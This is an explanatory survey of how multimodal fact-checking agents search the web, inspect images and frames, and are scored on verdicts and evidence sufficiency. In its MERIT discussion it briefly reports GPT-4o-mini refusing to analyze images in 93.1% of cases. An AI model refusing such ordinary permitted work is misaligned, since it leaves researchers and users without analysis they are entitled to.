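# Fact-checking images and video with multimodal models that can search the web and inspect frames

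## What does it mean for a model to fact-check with tools?

Fact-checking means comparing a public claim with evidence and reporting whether the claim holds. Organisations such as Snopes, PolitiFact and Full Fact employ people to do it, and much of what they check is visual. For *AMMeBa*, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) had 83 raters go through 135,838 English-language fact-checks published up to late 2023. About 80% of the recent claims depended on an image, a video or a recording, and more than 60% of those involved video.

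Researchers now use multimodal models, which are large language models that take images or video frames as well as text, for parts of this work. The model takes a post and returns a verdict (a label such as real or fake, supported or refuted), usually with a written explanation. Without tools, it has only the post and what it learned in training to work from. Tools let it request more information as it reasons. It writes a tool call, such as a search query or a time span in a video, and an ordinary program carries out the request and returns the result. An agent is a multimodal model that runs in a loop where it reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next.

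Judging whether the tools help means checking both the accuracy of a system's verdicts and the quality of the reasons it gives for them, since either can improve without the other.

### How images and videos mislead

Up to at least the end of 2023, the most common way to mislead people with a picture was to give a false account of when or where it comes from, who is in it or what is happening. This requires no software, and the picture is often unedited. Dufour and colleagues call this context manipulation, and it outnumbered edited and synthetic images at every point where they had enough data. A genuine picture used this way is called an out-of-context image. The false caption is often overlaid on the picture as text, so anyone who shares the image also shares the claim.

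People still put false captions on real footage. In June 2026, videos circulated as footage of protests in Albania against a Jared Kushner property project, but the Croatian fact-checkers Faktograf identified them as football fans gathering in Poland and Spain. *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), a monthly report from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), includes this case. EDMO's member organisations in the EU and Norway published 1,361 fact-checks that month, of which 210 (15%) dealt with content made or altered with AI. The other 85% include claims with no picture, so the figure doesn't show whether AI fakes are more common than false captions.

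| Deception | What someone does | Trace in the file | Outside evidence that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False caption | Attaches a false date, place, name or event to a genuine image or clip | Usually none | An earlier copy, or a page recording the true occasion |
| Edited pixels | Adds, removes or changes something in a real scene | Often, as irregular noise or compression | The unedited original |
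| Synthetic content | Generates some or all of the picture with AI | Often, as signs of synthesis | Records of the supposed event; a wholly synthetic image has no original |
| Selective cutting | Drops or reorders parts of one recording | Sometimes a join; none if the cut only trims an end | The full recording |
| Splicing | Joins footage from unrelated recordings | Often a join | The separate source recordings |
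| Staging | Acts out the scene for a camera | No digital trace, perhaps signs of acting | Records or tests of what the scene is meant to prove |

Others divide the field differently. *The Washington Post* sorted misleading video into missing context, deceptive editing and malicious transformation, a scheme that Poynter (2023) uses to teach teenagers. The benchmark in *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) has nine types in three families: generation, editing within one source, and editing across several. *Video Misinformation Detection* (Braun, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 computer-science papers and identifies eleven strategies, some of which (cherry-picked facts, a bad inference from good data) concern the argument more than the footage.

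A forensic trace in the file is weaker evidence than it seems. Honest editors splice footage too, and Braun and colleagues report that one research team blamed a drop in its detector's performance on training data that did not separate misleading splices from harmless ones. Photographing an image on a screen makes it much harder to analyze forensically. A claim can also be true when its image is synthetic, or false when the image is genuine. *VeriTaS* (2026) objects that almost all benchmarks use a single label, which often conflates the authenticity of the media with the truth of the claim.

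### Why a model working alone goes wrong

In an invented example, a user posts a photograph of a flooded high street with the caption "Harrowford this morning, 14 October 2026". The photograph shows a real flood in Harrowford, but it was taken in March 2019.

The photograph has not been altered, so forensic inspection would not reveal a problem. The model's training data ended before October 2026, so it cannot determine from stored knowledge whether Harrowford flooded that morning. It might have learned the 2019 picture during training, but that is unlikely for a single photograph from a local paper.

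Video adds another difficulty, because a model usually receives only a small sample of still frames. If it gets 16 evenly spaced frames from a three-minute clip, the frames are a little over eleven seconds apart, and a spliced-in shot of four seconds has only about a 36% chance of appearing in any of them. These gaps matter because the decisive evidence in a long and repetitive video tends to sit in a few short stretches, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FactGuard*.

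These gaps are dangerous because the model often fills them. Li and colleagues describe "cross-modal hallucinations", in which a model invents or misattributes visual or textual evidence that the input does not contain, then reasons from it to a confident verdict. For example, a model might write that a shop sign in the flood photograph carries a logo introduced in 2026 when no sign in the picture is legible. A reader cannot tell this claim from a real observation without going back to the picture.

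### One pass through the agent loop

The usual remedy comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a language model to alternate between a thought, an action and an observation. A thought is added to the model's context, where later steps can use it, but it changes nothing in the outside world. The original agent worked on text, and its three actions were searching Wikipedia for an entry, looking up a string on the page, and finishing with an answer.

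Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviScene*, adapt the loop to checking images. At turn $t$ the model has the image and $H_t$, the history of the investigation so far. From these it produces a short piece of reasoning $r_t$ and a tool call $a_t$, and the tool returns an observation $o_t$. The program appends all three to the history,

$$H_{t+1} = H_t + (r_t, a_t, o_t),$$

and the next turn begins. The loop ends when the model chooses to stop or uses up its budget, which in this system is 24 actions.

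For the Harrowford photograph, a good run might go like this:

1. Reason. The model notes that the caption asserts a date, that the date is unconfirmed, and that an earlier copy of the picture would refute it.
2. Search by image. The model calls reverse image search, which takes the picture itself as the query and returns pages carrying the same or similar images. One result is a local newspaper article about a flood in Harrowford.
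3. Read the page. So far the model has a title and a thumbnail. It calls a page reader and gets the article's text, with the date 11 March 2019.
4. Compare. The newspaper could have printed a different picture of the same street. The model calls a tool that sets the two images side by side, and finds the same van at the same angle and the same figure in a doorway.
5. Answer. Refuted: the photograph was already in print in March 2019, so it cannot show a morning in October 2026.

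A hasty agent skips the third and fourth steps. Wang and colleagues instruct their model to treat search results as unverified candidates, which it must open or compare before relying on them. They also warn that a search with no match does not by itself prove an image fake. One dated earlier copy is enough to refute "this morning" in the Harrowford caption, but finding none would not prove the caption true, because search engines may not have indexed the right page.

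Reverse image search is a standard fact-checking tool, so *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) builds part of its evidence collection on it. It is hard to say how often the search works. Dufour and colleagues found that nearly all fact-checks mentioning such a search reported a successful one, but they suspect that fact-checkers leave out the failures. If an image is wholly AI-generated, there is no original to find.

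### Right verdicts on bad grounds

Unsupported reasoning relies on something found in neither the input nor the retrieved evidence, even if the verdict is right. Evidence sufficiency is a separate test of whether the stated grounds are enough to establish the verdict. Four possible answers about the Harrowford photograph show how the grounds and the verdict can differ in quality.

| | Grounds sufficient | Grounds not sufficient |
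|---|---|---|
| Verdict right ("refuted") | A newspaper printed the same photograph in March 2019. | The water looks computer-generated. |
| Verdict wrong ("supported") | A newspaper page dated 14 October 2026 carries the photograph as that morning's. | The street matches Harrowford, so the caption is correct. |

The answer "the water looks computer-generated" gets full marks for accuracy, but it is a bad answer because it tells the reader something false about the picture. The same reasoning would also lead a model to reject a genuine flood photograph. The picture does support the remark about the street, but the street looked the same in 2019, so the match doesn't show when the picture was taken.

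Strictly, the lower-left cell should be empty, because true grounds cannot establish a wrong verdict. The answers in it have grounds that would be sufficient if the source were right, but in this case the newspaper made a mistake.

"Reliable" means different things for sources and for reasoning. A reliable source is a publisher or page that readers can trust to report correctly. A system's reasoning is reliable if, over many cases, the grounds it states exist and are enough to support its verdicts. An agent can misread a reliable newspaper or reason soundly from a blog with a forged date. Publisher signals, such as account verification, are useful but imperfect. In one dataset that Braun and colleagues cite, 81% of real-news publishers had verified accounts, compared with 11% of fake-news publishers.

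As early as 2022, Yao and colleagues distinguished right answers from sound reasoning, using text-only questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages. They sampled 50 right and 50 wrong answers from a model that only reasoned, and the same from their tool-using agent, and labelled the reasoning by hand. Among the right answers, 14% relied on invented facts or reasoning without tools and 6% with them, but that is only seven answers against three, too few to support a strong conclusion. The difference was much larger among the wrong answers, where invention accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none with them. The agent's failures included faulty reasoning (47%, counting loops in which it repeated the same steps) and searches that returned nothing useful (23%).

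In the paper that introduced the loop, the agent's answers to those questions were better grounded but slightly less accurate overall, 27.4% against 29.4%. On a second test, which asked for verdicts on claims that could be checked against Wikipedia, the agent was more accurate, 60.9% against 56.3%.

### How to score the verdicts

Suppose a system checks 100 posts, of which 80 are misleading and 20 genuine.

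| | System answers "misleading" | System answers "genuine" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Genuine posts | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The standard measures follow from these four counts. The last column gives the scores of a useless system that answers "misleading" every time.

| Measure | Meaning | This system | Always "misleading" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right: (72 + 10) / 100 | 82% | 80% |
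| Precision | Share of "misleading" verdicts that are right: 72 / 82 | 87.8% | 80% |
| Recall | Share of misleading posts that the system catches: 72 / 80 | 90% | 100% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 72 / (2 × 72 + 10 + 8) | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the recall on misleading posts and the recall on genuine posts: (90% + 50%) / 2 | 70% | 50% |

The two systems tie on F1 and nearly tie on accuracy because misleading posts make up most of the test. Balanced accuracy separates them because it gives the genuine posts as much weight as the misleading ones, however few there are. Macro F1 does something similar by computing F1 for each class and averaging the two, which gives 70.8% for one system and 44.4% for the other.

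Real test sets are often this unbalanced. Wang and colleagues use 1,527 test images, of which 1,150 are refuted, so a system that labeled every image as refuted would reach 75% accuracy and 50% balanced accuracy.

None of these measures accounts for the grounds for a verdict. On the same test, GPT-5.5 without tools reached a balanced accuracy of 75.87%, but it gave a correct verdict with sufficient grounds on only 3.67% of the images.

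## How does search help a model check an image and its caption, and how much more accurate are the verdicts?

The gain from search depends heavily on whether the model could already have known the answer. *DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4o a set of search tools, and its accuracy on pairs of images and captions rose from 78.7% to 83.9%. On claims that fact-checkers reviewed after the model's training data ended, accuracy rose from 35.2% to 69.7%. Without search, GPT-4o did worse on this second test than a system that always answered "refuted", which would get 43%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the tests differ in other ways (the first has two labels and the second has four).

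### From a post to a verdict

*Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a post on X with a photograph that supposedly showed a "Muslim congresswoman" training at an Al Qaeda camp. The claim is false and plays on a religious stereotype. Checking a post like this takes roughly six steps, though many systems merge or skip some.

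The system first rewrites the post as a claim that makes sense by itself, then splits the claim into questions about who the congresswoman is and when and where the photograph was taken.

The simplest text search method, BM25, ranks pages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. A slower method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to passages so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Systems often make a shortlist with BM25, then use embeddings to choose from it. *Take It All* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) shortlists 1,000 candidates with BM25 and keeps five.

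Pages that debunk a claim are persistently hard to find by searching, because they use words such as "hoax" or "false" that the claim itself rarely contains. *REVEAL* (Tariq and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) has a model write a made-up version of the passage it needs, then searches for real passages that resemble it. This raised the share of the reference evidence that the system found from 24.5% to 27.9%.

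Reverse image search, which looks up the photograph itself, sometimes returns nothing. Ullrich and Drchal (2026) report in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* that Google Lens often had no results for claims from a few years back or for images with graphic content.

Most systems then open the pages, but many pages, especially Facebook and Instagram posts, don't load properly for a program. According to *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, one team extracted 24.4% more text about the claims from the same list of addresses by loading them in an automated browser.

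The next step is to compare the pictures, as in the Harrowford example. Ullrich and Drchal skip this step. Their model receives the text of each page and a note that a similar image appeared there, but not the image itself. In DEFAME, the model sometimes answered "supported" as soon as it found any picture that fitted the caption.

Finally, the model reads the evidence and gives a verdict. It needs to consider the evidence together, because a single fact is often not enough. In the congresswoman case, the search found that the woman was born in 1982 and that the photograph dates from 1978. These facts refute the post only when combined, because they show that the photograph was taken before she was born.

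### Fixed pipelines and agents that choose their tools

Some systems put every post through the same stages. In *MERIT*, by Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o-mini checks the picture for signs that it is synthetic or edited, judges whether it shows what the headline describes, and answers questions about the headline from web search results. A final prompt combines the three findings under written rules, and MERIT labels a post genuine only if all three are favorable. The search stage runs three rounds of three questions, each round building on earlier answers. It uses snippets from up to five results per question without opening the pages, and MERIT has no reverse image search.

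*RAMA* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also fixes the order of the stages, but its first stage is a small agent that searches and browses until it has enough material to write a summary. Three judges then look at the image, the caption and the summary, and decide by majority vote. Two of the judges are the same model with different prompts.

DEFAME leaves more of the decisions to the model. At the start of each round, GPT-4o picks from four tools: web search, image search from a text query, reverse image search, and a geolocation tool that estimates which country a picture comes from. It summarizes the results, reasons about them and proposes a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough information", it plans another round, with a limit of three rounds. The tools exclude major fact-checking sites and, when the claim's date is known, anything published after it.

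*T2Agent* (2025) goes furthest in this direction. It treats a check as a search through a tree, whose first branches stand for possible kinds of deception: false text, a fake picture, or a mismatch between the two. At each step the program extends the branch $s$ with the highest value of

$$\text{UCT}(s) = \frac{V(s)}{N(s)+1} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N_p+1)}{N(s)+1}},$$

where $N(s)$ counts the visits to that branch, $N_p$ counts the visits to its parent, and $C$ is a constant. $V(s)$ is a score that combines how sound the reasoning looks with how strongly the evidence supports its conclusion. The first term favors branches that have gone well, and the second favors branches that the program has neglected. If a branch comes back as genuine with high confidence, the program stops extending it and spends its effort elsewhere.

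It's unclear whether this freedom to plan makes verdicts more accurate. When Braun, Rothermel and colleagues replaced DEFAME's planning with a fixed schedule that ran every tool once, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 1.7 points across three datasets. The largest drop was on a dataset where DEFAME's own score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. Planning did save a lot of computation.

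*T2Agent* reports a much larger effect. On a four-way classification task with GPT-4.1 nano, an older fixed pipeline called MMD-Agent got 42.4% right, tree search with basic tools got 53.4%, and tree search with additional tools (Google search and a recognizer for objects in the picture) got 56.9%. However, the 11-point gain from MMD-Agent to tree search isn't purely the effect of flexible search, because the whole system changed.

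Upravitelev and colleagues run every retriever on every claim instead of letting a model choose, because they worried that it might pick the wrong tool and never recover. Their system came second in a 2026 competition. Overall, the choice of tools seems to matter less than having the right ones available and being able to search again.

### What each tool adds

The DEFAME ablations remove one component at a time. VERITE contains genuine and false image captions, MOCHEG contains text claims, and ClaimReview2024+ contains 300 claims from after GPT-4o's cutoff, 140 of which include an image.

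| Accuracy (%) | VERITE | MOCHEG | ClaimReview2024+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without tools | 78.7 | 53.7 | 35.2 |
| DEFAME, complete | 83.9 | 59.2 | 69.7 |
| Without reverse image search | 73.7 | 58.2 | 64.0 |
| Without web search | 81.8 | 42.0 | 59.7 |
| Without image search from text | 81.4 | 57.8 | 63.7 |
| Without geolocation | 80.6 | 58.3 | 65.7 |
| Fixed tool schedule | 83.0 | 58.7 | 68.0 |
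| One round only | 82.8 | 47.7 | 63.3 |

Reverse image search matters most for captions, where removing it lowers the agent's score by 10.2 points. Without it, the agent does worse than GPT-4o with no tools. A plausible explanation is that the remaining tools find pages about the event in the caption, and a false caption often names a real event. The model then has good evidence that the event happened but none about where the picture came from. Web search matters most for text claims, and without it the agent also does worse than GPT-4o alone.

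As the last row shows, limiting DEFAME to one round of evidence gathering lowered its score by 11.5 points on MOCHEG and 6.4 on the recent claims, but only 1.1 on VERITE.

RAMA also measured the effect of search, keeping the model the same. Yang and colleagues tested three combinations of model and prompt, with and without the retrieved summary, on 1,000 images whose captions either fit the image or took it out of context. With the summary, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 81.5%, from 83.3% to 89.1%, and from 86.7% to 90.0%. Voting among judges then raised accuracy to 91.0%, so most of the improvement came from the evidence.

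Search helped with both true and false claims. One test image shows a Dutch metro train balanced on a giant sculpture of a whale's tail. It looks fake, but the retriever found news reports that confirmed it. For a false report that Will Smith and his son had died, the retriever found articles that had already exposed the hoax. Finding such articles is leakage if the aim is to measure how well a system checks a claim that nobody has checked before, and it probably accounts for some of RAMA's gain.

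### How much of MERIT's lead comes from its design?

Shopnil and colleagues tested MERIT on 1,000 pairs from MMFakeBench, a benchmark of 11,000 image-text pairs. About 70% of them are misinformation, with false text, a fake or edited picture, or a genuine picture with text that doesn't match it. MERIT's F1 was 81.65%, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier result they cite, from MMD-Agent running on GPT-4V.

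That gap of 7.65 points is hard to interpret because the two systems use different models and their F1 scores are almost certainly calculated differently. MMD-Agent's 74.0% comes with a precision of 73.4%, a recall of 75.5% and an accuracy of 76.8%. If that precision and recall were for misinformation alone, accuracy on the 700 misleading and 300 genuine posts would be about 64%. The reported figures are consistent only if precision and recall are averages over the two classes, which makes 74.0% a macro F1. MERIT's 81.65% is for misinformation alone. Its macro F1 works out at 71.5% and its accuracy is 75.1%, both lower than the older MMD-Agent's.

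A second experiment avoids both problems. Shopnil and colleagues rebuilt MMD-Agent on GPT-4o-mini, the model that MERIT uses, and scored both systems the same way. Any difference should come from the design of the systems, not the underlying model. The counts, macro F1 and MMD-Agent's balanced accuracy below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Both on GPT-4o-mini | MMD-Agent | MERIT |
|---|---|---|
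| Misleading posts caught, of 700 | 511 | 554 |
| Genuine posts wrongly flagged, of 300 | 86 | 103 |
| F1 on misinformation | 78.8% | 81.65% |
| Macro F1 | 69.8% | 71.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.2% | 72.4% |

MERIT catches 43 more misleading posts than MMD-Agent (a gain of 6.14 points in recall) but wrongly flags 17 more genuine ones, and the two have nearly the same balanced accuracy. Part of the difference comes from where each system sets the threshold between suspicious and acceptable. ROC-AUC, the chance that a random misleading post gets a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one, doesn't depend on that threshold. It is 0.777 for MERIT and 0.723 for MMD-Agent, so MERIT's design probably helps somewhat.

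The rebuilt MMD-Agent was also handicapped, because GPT-4o-mini refused to analyze the image in 93.1% of cases and Wikipedia had too little information for 54.6% of the queries. The same-model comparison is much fairer than the headline comparison, but it still overstates MERIT's advantage.

Web search has a mixed effect in MERIT. Removing it cut detection of false text from 84.3% to 68.7%, but it also cut false alarms on genuine posts from 34.3% to 23.7%, and balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 72.4% to 73.9%. MERIT tends to count sparse search results against a post. For example, it flagged a true story about Northwestern University winning the Gator Bowl, a college football game, because few pages covered the game. On genuine pictures with the wrong text, search raised detection by only 2.3 points, probably because MERIT searches for the headline and never for the picture.

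### AVerImaTeC: real claims and a fixed store of pages

Unlike MMFakeBench, which includes machine-made examples, AVerImaTeC consists of 1,297 real image-text claims that annotators took from fact-checking articles. For each claim, they wrote the questions a checker would need to ask, answered them from sources older than the claim, and added a verdict and a short justification. The four possible verdicts are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The dataset has 793 claims for training, 152 for development and 352 for testing.

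Web search costs money and its results change, so the organizers of a 2026 competition supplied a fixed store of pages. For the test claims, the store lists about 786,000 addresses from text searches and about 9,700 from reverse image searches. About 503,000 of the text-search addresses yielded readable text. The organizers left out fact-checking sites and filtered by date to exclude pages newer than the claim. They added decoys by searching for altered versions of each claim. They also included every page the annotators had relied on, and wrote some of the queries using the annotators' answers. Entrants could therefore count on the right address being in the store, whereas a search of the open web might not find it.

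A verdict earns credit only if it is right and its evidence score exceeds 0.3. The evidence score is the share of the annotators' evidence that a model judge also finds in the system's evidence. Annotators supplied about three pieces of evidence per test claim. Matching one piece out of three is enough, but a claim with four needs two matches.

| Team | Main model | Evidence score | Final score |
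|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.536 | 0.546 |
| ADA-AGGR (Upravitelev and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.463 | 0.537 |
| AIC CTU (Ullrich and Drchal) | GPT-5.1 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| XxP | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.270 | 0.256 |
| REVEAL (Tariq and Kementchedjhieva) | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.277 | 0.236 |
| fv | not listed | 0.163 | 0.159 |
| Organizers' baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.171 | 0.114 |

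The top two systems are three claims apart (192 and 189 out of 352). The winner beat the baseline by a wide margin, but that reflects better models as well as better search. Upravitelev and colleagues ran the same pipeline on the development claims with three models and scored 0.251 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.307 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.447 with Gemini 3 Pro. When they ignored the evidence requirement, their best version got 90.1% of verdicts right, but 92.8% of the development claims are refuted, so answering "refuted" every time would have been more accurate.

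Ullrich and Drchal built the simplest of the strong entries, with two retrievers and a single call to GPT-5.1. The first retriever finds the 20 passages in the store closest to the claim and keeps seven, chosen partly for variety. The second sends each image to Google Lens, discards pages that are newer than the claim or won't load, and keeps up to nine. The model call costs about $0.013 per claim and the image search $0.003 per image, and loading the pages costs extra. They didn't test the system without reverse image search, so we can't tell from their result how much it contributed.

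On the development claims, the final score rose from 0.31 to 0.39 when they submitted each answer with its question and any matching image, rather than the answer alone. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from how each entrant wrote up its findings.

The judge is another source of doubt. When entrants rated by hand how much of the reference the evidence covered, two human raters' scores correlated at about 0.50. The judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.31, and at only 0.06 for HUMANE's evidence. HUMANE submitted only text, while some reference items include an image, which human raters often considered unnecessary. The overall ranking of the teams still largely matched the human ratings.

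The organizers report that no entrant scored above 0.14 on claims where the right answer was "not enough evidence", and the winner scored zero. REVEAL also scored zero on supported claims, which make up about 49 of the 352. It gives the most weight to queries that add words such as "hoax" and "fact check" to the claim, which seems to push it toward refuting claims. In one development example, it answered "refuted" to the claim that a Finnish boulder had stood on another rock for 11,000 years, after finding a page that gave 11,500 years.

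### More evidence can make verdicts worse

Extra evidence gives a model more chances to go wrong, and the boulder is one example. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) tests this for images. It gives each model text claims from MOCHEG along with the text evidence that professional fact-checkers had collected, then adds either the fact-checkers' own image or one that a program retrieved.

| Accuracy (%) | Text only | With the fact-checkers' image | With a retrieved image |
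|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 50.9 | 50.6 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 49.6 | 46.2 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o | 64.2 | 63.5 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7 | 62.0 | 59.6 |

All four models did worse with an image than without one, and worse still when the image was retrieved. The drops were small for the stronger models, at least with the fact-checkers' images. On the validation claims, adding the image changed GPT-4o's answer from wrong to right in 51 cases and from right to wrong in 61. Two annotators judged 80 of those 112 images unnecessary because they repeated the text or were irrelevant to the point (a portrait of someone the claim mentions, for example). The other 32 carried information that the text lacked, such as a still from *The Simpsons* that was directly relevant to a claim about what a character says in an episode.

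The proposed remedy is to have one model decide whether the image is needed before another gives the verdict. There seems to be room for improvement, since GPT-4o would reach 68.0% if it were always given the input that led to the right answer. That ceiling is somewhat generous, because any model whose answers vary will score higher if it gets several attempts and only the best one counts. The claims are all text, so the experiment tests images only as evidence and does not show that a checker can ignore a picture that is part of the claim.

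Papadopoulos and colleagues study that second kind of post. Their dataset has 5,704 posts from X, about half of them misleading according to Community Notes, X's system of user-written notes. Before any verdict, a model reads each retrieved article and copies out only the passages that bear on the claim, with a median length of 61 words. For 919 posts, it found no such passage in any article. Text search supplied 79.4% of the passages and image search 20.6%.

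Their classifier, TRENT, is a small trained network that makes three comparisons: the post's text with the evidence, its image with the evidence, and the text with the image. For each comparison it takes two lists of numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and builds

$$[\,z_1;\ z_2;\ |z_1 - z_2|;\ z_1 \odot z_2\,],$$

where the third part is large where the lists differ and the fourth multiplies them entry by entry, so that it is large where both are. The idea is to make contradiction and agreement easy to detect, when they might get lost if the network mixed everything together at once. TRENT beat both specialized systems and commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, and removing the passage extraction or the reranking of evidence made it less accurate. It did have the advantage of training on posts from the same collection. Also, 49.9% of the retrieved articles are newer than the post they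 bear on, so the authors ran further tests with older articles only, which are closer to the situation of someone checking a fresh claim.

A deepfake detector provides evidence about the pixels rather than the event. MERIT's image check plays this role, although it is a prompt that asks GPT-4o-mini to look for warped hands or impossible scenes, and it doesn't measure noise or compression as a pixel-level detector would. On a benchmark with many synthetic images, removing the check reduced MERIT's detection of fake and edited pictures from 92% to 56% and slightly increased false alarms on genuine posts.

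Such a check is risky when it can decide the verdict alone. MERIT labels a post misinformation if it finds, with confidence above 0.6, that the image is AI-generated, whatever the web search found. *T2Agent* labels a whole post fake if any one branch returns a verdict of fake with high confidence. Under these rules, a detector that mistakes heavy compression for AI generation would override a newspaper page that confirms the photograph, and a true report with an AI illustration would be labeled false. It is unclear from these systems how often this happens with real pixel-level detectors. DEFAME has no such detector, Papadopoulos and colleagues leave out manipulated and AI-generated images, and *T2Agent* includes a forgery detector among its possible tools but doesn't measure what it contributes.

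## Does search make the reasoning better supported, or only the verdict more accurate?

Search improves the reasons a model gives much more than it improves the verdicts. The clearest evidence comes from EviScene, an image-checking agent built by Wang and colleagues, who ran the same models with and without tools and scored verdicts and grounds separately. With tools, GPT-5.5 judged only 19 more images correctly out of 1,527, but the number of correct verdicts with sufficient grounds rose by 715. Part of the 715 increase comes from how Wang and colleagues measured it, and about a third of GPT-5.5's correct verdicts still lacked sufficient grounds even with tools.

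### An image with no claim attached

The model receives an image and a general instruction to verify it, but no caption or post, so it has to work out which fact matters. In one test case, the answer depends on whether a museum had opened or was still under construction, so a page that only confirms the museum's name and location isn't enough.

The images come from EviLens, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues assembled in five ways.

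| Origin of the image | Label | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Generated to show a documented situation | Supported | 2,073 |
| Collected from the web and corroborated | Supported | 1,041 |
| Generated from a documented situation, with one detail or relation changed | Refuted | 3,106 |
| Generated to show real people or things in an invented situation | Refuted | 3,067 |
| Collected from fact-checks | Refuted | 887 |
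| Total | | 10,174 |

The label depends on what the image depicts, so an AI-generated picture of a real event counts as supported. The refuted images cover twelve kinds of error, including invented meetings, wrong scores, false dates and fake social media accounts. Two experts reviewed each image, and a third settled disagreements.

Wang and colleagues generated 1,238 (81%) of the 1,527 test images for the benchmark and took the other 289 from the web. The results therefore mostly concern errors made for the benchmark, which may differ from those in the misleading images that people share.

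The agent has three groups of tools. Visual tools describe the scene, read text, count objects and zoom in on details. Retrieval tools search the web, search for images from a text query, and run reverse image searches. Evidence tools open pages and compare the input with a reference image. The agent can take up to 24 actions, including at most 16 web searches and two reverse image searches. Wang and colleagues blocked access to fact-checking sites.

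### What counts as sufficient grounds

Their main measure of reasoning is the Strict Evidence Sufficiency Rate (SESR), the share of all test images for which the verdict is correct and the answer gives sufficient grounds for it:

$$\text{SESR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i.$$

Here $N$ is 1,527, and $e_i$ is 1 if the answer for image $i$ passes both tests and 0 otherwise.

Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, judges each answer against reference material that the tested models never see. It checks that the verdict is right, that the answer addresses the relevant fact about the image, and that the stated grounds establish that fact. An answer can also pass by establishing a different fact that settles the matter. For example, if a poster in the picture places the scene at a festival in Spain, proof that the picture was taken in Brazil would be enough.

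Researchers have scored labels and evidence together for years. In *FEVER* (2018), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues introduced 185,445 text claims to check against Wikipedia. Their best system labeled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to supply the correct evidence. In *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), a "supported" or "refuted" label counted only if the system also returned at least one complete set of the sentences that annotators had marked. SESR is more flexible because it accepts any source that establishes the point, but it also depends more on the judge's assessment.

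### Grounds improve even when verdicts don't

Five models took the test both ways. The last column below is calculated from the reported rates.

| Without tools → with tools | Balanced accuracy (%) | SESR (%) | Correct verdicts with sufficient grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.87 → 78.13 | 3.67 → 50.49 | 5% → 67% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.64 → 81.57 | 9.10 → 42.89 | 12% → 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.58 → 62.42 | 5.57 → 32.68 | 7% → 41% |
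| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.68 → 71.72 | 6.68 → 43.29 | 9% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.70 → 72.34 | 1.70 → 42.89 | 3% → 52% |

The most striking case is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave much better reasons for its refutations when it could search but was no more accurate overall. Without tools it recognized 96.52% of the refuted images but only 28.65% of the supported ones, because it answered "refuted" to almost everything. Tools hardly changed these rates (95.13% and 29.71%), and its total of correct verdicts fell slightly, from 1,218 to 1,206. But the number of correct verdicts with sufficient grounds rose from 85 to 499.

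GPT-5.5's gain of 2.26 points in balanced accuracy comes from classifying 16 more supported images and three more refuted ones correctly. That could be chance, because models can give different verdicts on identical requests. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, sent each of 293 requests twice to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with its randomness setting at zero, and 20 verdicts changed. Most of the changes canceled out, so overall accuracy barely moved, but a difference of a few points between two single runs is still weak evidence. The gains of about six points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B are more convincing.

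Other studies also find uneven gains in verdicts. *WorldFact-Bench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also tests single images with no claim attached. Each of its 1,000 test pairs consists of an original image and a copy with one factual detail edited. The model sees the two images separately and gets credit only if it judges both correctly. Retrieval raised Kimi K2.6's score from 12.90% to 26.89%, but Qwen3-VL-8B's only from 8.06% to 14.82% and InternVL3.5-8B's from 8.86% to 10.06%. Guessing at random on each image would get 25% of pairs right. The smaller models score below that because they tend to give both images in a pair the same label.

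The choice of measure matters here too. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the reported rates, fell slightly with retrieval for both small models (from 52.4% to 50.7% for Qwen and from 50.1% to 47.7% for InternVL) but rose from 53.1% to 62.9% for Kimi K2.6.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 text claims that PolitiFact had checked. Web search brought only moderate gains, even though the fact-checks were online. Giving the models selected PolitiFact summaries instead raised macro F1 by 233% on average, but this task is much easier because a professional has already done the checking.

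### A third of the correct verdicts still lack sufficient grounds

The counts behind GPT-5.5's result with tools are easy to recover:

1. It recognized 83.82% of the 377 supported images, which is 316.
2. It recognized 72.43% of the 1,150 refuted images, which is 833.
3. Its verdict was therefore correct on 1,149 images. (Answering "refuted" every time would have scored 1,150.)
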